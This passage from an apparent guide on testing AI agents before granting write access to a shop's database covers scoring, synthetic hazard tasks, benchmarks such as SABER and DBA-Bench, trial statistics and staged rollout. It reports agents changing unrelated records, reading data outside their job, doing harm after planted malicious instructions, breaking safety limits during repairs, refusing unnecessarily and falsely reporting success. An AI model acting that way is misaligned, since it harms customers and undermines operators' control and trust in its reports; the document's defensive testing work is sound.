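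Suppose a correct refund for the kettle changes four rows: a new refund, the order, and two outbox rows for the payment and the email. The agent gets three right, omits the email row, and also changes the delivery date of somebody else's order. It scores 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The extra row is arguably the worse of the two errors, and a check limited to order 1042 would miss it. In one of Roy and Hölzel's project-management application workflows, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 47 extra rows.

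A row with a $120 refund instead of a $40 one would still count as matched. Roy and Hölzel score the values separately by averaging the similarity of all fields, so one wrong amount may lower that score only slightly. A release test should require amounts to be exactly right.

Scoring the final state also misses what the agent did to reach it, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out. An agent that reads every customer's address before making a correct refund leaves the tables in the same state as one that reads a single order. The team should therefore log every tool call and check the log against separate rules.

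### Building the test

The study by Kaya and colleagues is a good model for the database part. A shop could build its own version in six steps:

1. **Make a synthetic copy.** It needs invented customers and orders, both a production and a staging database, and stand-ins for the payment provider and the email service that record every request. The stand-ins are an inference from the duplicate payments in other studies, since Kaya and colleagues tested only databases.
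2. **Mark rows that must survive.** Kaya and colleagues identified each "legal hold" record by a hash (a short fingerprint) of its original fields. A task that properly adds a new column then doesn't count as damage.
3. **Write tasks with hazards that the prompt doesn't mention.** In one of theirs, the user says there is a code freeze and asks only how many orders were cancelled. Another asks for a 10% price rise on orders from Turkish customers, which is easy to apply to everyone.
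4. **Add ordinary tasks without a hazard**, such as marking one order as shipped. Otherwise an agent that does nothing would look perfectly safe.
5. **Inject faults.** Mohammadi and colleagues made calls fail before they ran, after they took effect, and during compensation, and also caused timeouts and duplicate deliveries.
6. **Compare everything that could have changed.** This includes accounts, permissions, settings and rules for deleting old data, as well as the rows.

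The scoring program also needs testing. Before their experiment, Kaya and colleagues deliberately damaged each database and confirmed that the comparison detected the damage. Some of their scoring results were still questionable. The scorer counted a renamed orders table as lost although every row was intact, and a separate measure of attempted damage flagged 90% of the trials in which the user had asked for a small deletion. Someone should read the transcripts of all the failures and a sample of the passes.

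A clean result also means little if the agent never encountered the hazard. For example, the agent never encountered the planted credential in the task built around it. The log should record whether each hazard appeared in something the agent read.

A script can test permissions and constraints without a model. It can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a refund, drop a table, skip an approval and connect to the wrong environment. The database responds the same way every time, so one attempt at each is enough. The script should run again after every change to the accounts or the schema.

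### What public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but their tools and rules differ from the company's own. The best known for business agents is τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight booking or a shop order. An agent passes only if the final database matches the expected one, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). τ-bench also measures whether the agent passes the same task every time.

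The original τ-bench airline tasks are now a poor guide to how well an agent performs. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 tasks. Another Princeton page, *TAU-bench Airline*, no longer counts results from one agent setup because test examples had leaked into the demonstrations the agent saw.

τ-bench has two successors. In τ²-bench, the customer can also act on the shared system, for example while fixing a phone connection. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents.

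Other benchmarks measure things that matter for live data:

- *AutomationBench* tests work across several business applications. In the version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, breaking any business rule reduces a task's score to zero.
- Thinkingbox-Bench, by Li and colleagues, checks for missing and extra changes and runs every task 20 times.
- Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DBA-Bench*, set 106 repair jobs on running PostgreSQL databases. A "safe pass" requires a repair that also respects safety limits.
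- Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave coding agents 716 tasks with a hazard in the project files, the tool outputs or the choice of method. The score combines harmful command patterns with changes in the final state.

| Benchmark | Best result | How current it is |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom tasks | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 (LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*) | Too close to the maximum to separate current models |
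| τ³-bench, banking tasks | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max (Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*) | Current; the launch figure of about 25% is out of date |
| AutomationBench | 41.6% of tasks fully completed with no rule broken, GPT-6 Astra | Fairly current; the original "below 10%" is out of date |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | 66.5% on a single attempt, Claude Opus 5 | Fairly current; it includes GPT-6 Astra, at 58.3% |
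| DBA-Bench | 17.9% safe passes, against 93.4% for a human administrator | Out of date; published in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra |
| SABER | 54.7% harmful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 | Out of date; its newest models are from early 2026 |

SABER's 54.7% harm rate for Claude Opus 4.6 isn't a rate for ordinary work, because every task contains a hazard. It also leaves out runs in which the agent failed without doing harm or refused unnecessarily. With those included, the model did harm in about 47% of runs. The comparison between kinds of hazard will probably stay useful longer than the scores. On average, models did harm in 68.3% of counted runs when the danger was only a risky shortcut, nearly as often as when someone had planted malicious instructions (70.1%). The rate was 82.5% when the project's own files contained a warning, which is a reason not to rely on a README to protect a production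 database.

In DBA-Bench, the automated systems repaired the fault in 19.6% of runs but passed safely in only 12.4%, which suggests that more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety limit. Newer models probably repair more faults, but a benchmark that reports only repairs can't show whether they also break fewer safety limits.

The repeated runs in Thinkingbox-Bench are the most useful for a shop. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so for only about 0.03%. The model therefore succeeds almost every time on some tasks and usually fails on others, and the shop has to find out which of its own tasks the model can do reliably. Kimi-K3 was less consistent, with a success rate of 57.4% on a single attempt and 17.6% on all 20.

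Most of Claude Opus 5's failures came from tool errors or unsuccessful lookups that it didn't recover from. Only 2.0% of the failures were classed mainly as wrong updates, or about 0.7% of all attempts. At 200 tasks a day, that would still be more than one wrong update a day. The true rate may be higher, because each failed run got only one label and an agent that mishandles a tool error can also leave wrong data.

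### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trials without damaging anything. If its failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1% with the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent running 200 tasks a day would fail about twice a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

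| Clean independent trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 a month |

Repeated trials of one task don't count as independent, because they usually end the same way. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, they did so about 95% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable when losses are rare, but with a loss rate of 10%, two independent trials would agree only 82% of the time. Running one task 300 times therefore mostly measures how the agent handles that task.

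The 432 trials on Cassandra produced no permanent loss, but the upper limit this puts on the failure rate depends on how many of the trials are independent. If all of them are, the limit is about 0.7%. Counting each wording of a task once leaves 36 clean trials and raises the limit to 8%, while counting each task once leaves 12 and raises it to 22%. The real limit is probably somewhere between 0.7% and 22%.

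A team should use most of its test runs to cover different tasks, repeating each task perhaps three to five times to find the unstable ones. This range is an inference, and a team whose results vary more should repeat more. The team should also fix the number of trials in advance. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials cleanly, so a team that tries ten slightly different prompts, with 300 trials each, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one clean batch. The final test should use tasks that the team has not already used to improve the agent.

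The arithmetic applies to production only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. A test set full of hazardous tasks will overstate the daily failure rate, while a set of easy refunds will understate it. It is better to keep one set sampled from the kinds of requests the shop actually gets and another of hazardous tasks, and never to average their results.

Showing through trials that an agent will almost never delete the database is impractical. Ruling out a rate above one deletion in ten years at 200 tasks a day would take about 2.2 million trials without a deletion. The business has to use permissions to make that kind of failure impossible, and use trials to estimate how often the remaining small, repairable mistakes occur. Many businesses can tolerate a wrong refund that costs $80 once every five days, although one that handles medical records may not.

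### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a good synthetic test leaves out requests that nobody thought of, so the agent should get access to production gradually. The four stages below and their limits and thresholds are an inference from the evidence, and none of the benchmark studies tested such a sequence. The numbers are for a shop with 200 tasks a day.

| Stage | Evidence needed first | Signs that should reverse it |
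|---|---|---|
| **Read-only:** the agent looks up cases and suggests answers | Scripts confirm that its account can't write, and the synthetic test shows no reading outside its job | Slow queries, reads of unrelated customers, or attempts to log in under another name |
| **Proposed writes:** its changes go to a separate table | 300 varied synthetic tasks without a harmful change | Proposals that touch unrelated records, or reports that don't match the proposals |
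| **Small reversible writes:** one row at a time, up to 20 a day, with the old value saved | 3,000 real proposals without a harmful one, and a recent successful restore test | Any broken invariant, unexplained row or false report of success |
| **Wider writes:** higher daily limits, and payments up to a set amount | A month of small writes that agree with outside records | The same signs, or a refund total that differs from the payment provider's |

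The second stage provides most of the evidence, because the agent sees real requests while its mistakes do no harm. Staff handle each case as usual without seeing the agent's proposal, and a program then compares the proposal with what they did. When they differ, someone has to investigate, because the employee may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that approvers let many forbidden actions through, so this comparison is more reliable than asking staff to approve proposals.

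At 200 tasks a day, 3,000 proposals take 15 days. Most may be simple refunds, so the shop should also set a minimum for each rarer kind, such as partial refunds or orders with two payments. If any proposal is harmful, the team should fix the cause, add the case to the test set, and then restart the count.

Roy and Hölzel's software could be used for this testing. It splits each table into a base table that holds the live data and a second table that holds the agent's changes. A view, which is a stored query that programs can use like a table, combines the two. The agent sees its own changes, while everyone else sees only the live data. Roy and Hölzel mention that this could protect a live system, but they tested it only for scoring. The software isolates only database writes, so the payment and email tools would still need stand-ins.

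If the agent makes 600 writes without a failure in the first month of the third stage, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%. The proposals had already set a lower upper bound than that, so this stage mainly tests the safeguards around the agent. Staff should deliberately undo some of the changes, set off an alarm and practise cutting off the agent's account while the daily limit keeps any damage small.

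When a check fails, the system should automatically withdraw the agent's write permission without waiting for a diagnosis, and a person should decide when to restore it.

Teams should rerun the synthetic test whenever they change the agent's model, prompt or tool descriptions, even if the change looks like an improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% on Thinkingbox-Bench, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%. Small changes to the tools can matter even more. In Roy and Hölzel's application, the prompts used the word "issue" but the tools used "work item". After they added "issue" to the tools and made related fixes, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.79.
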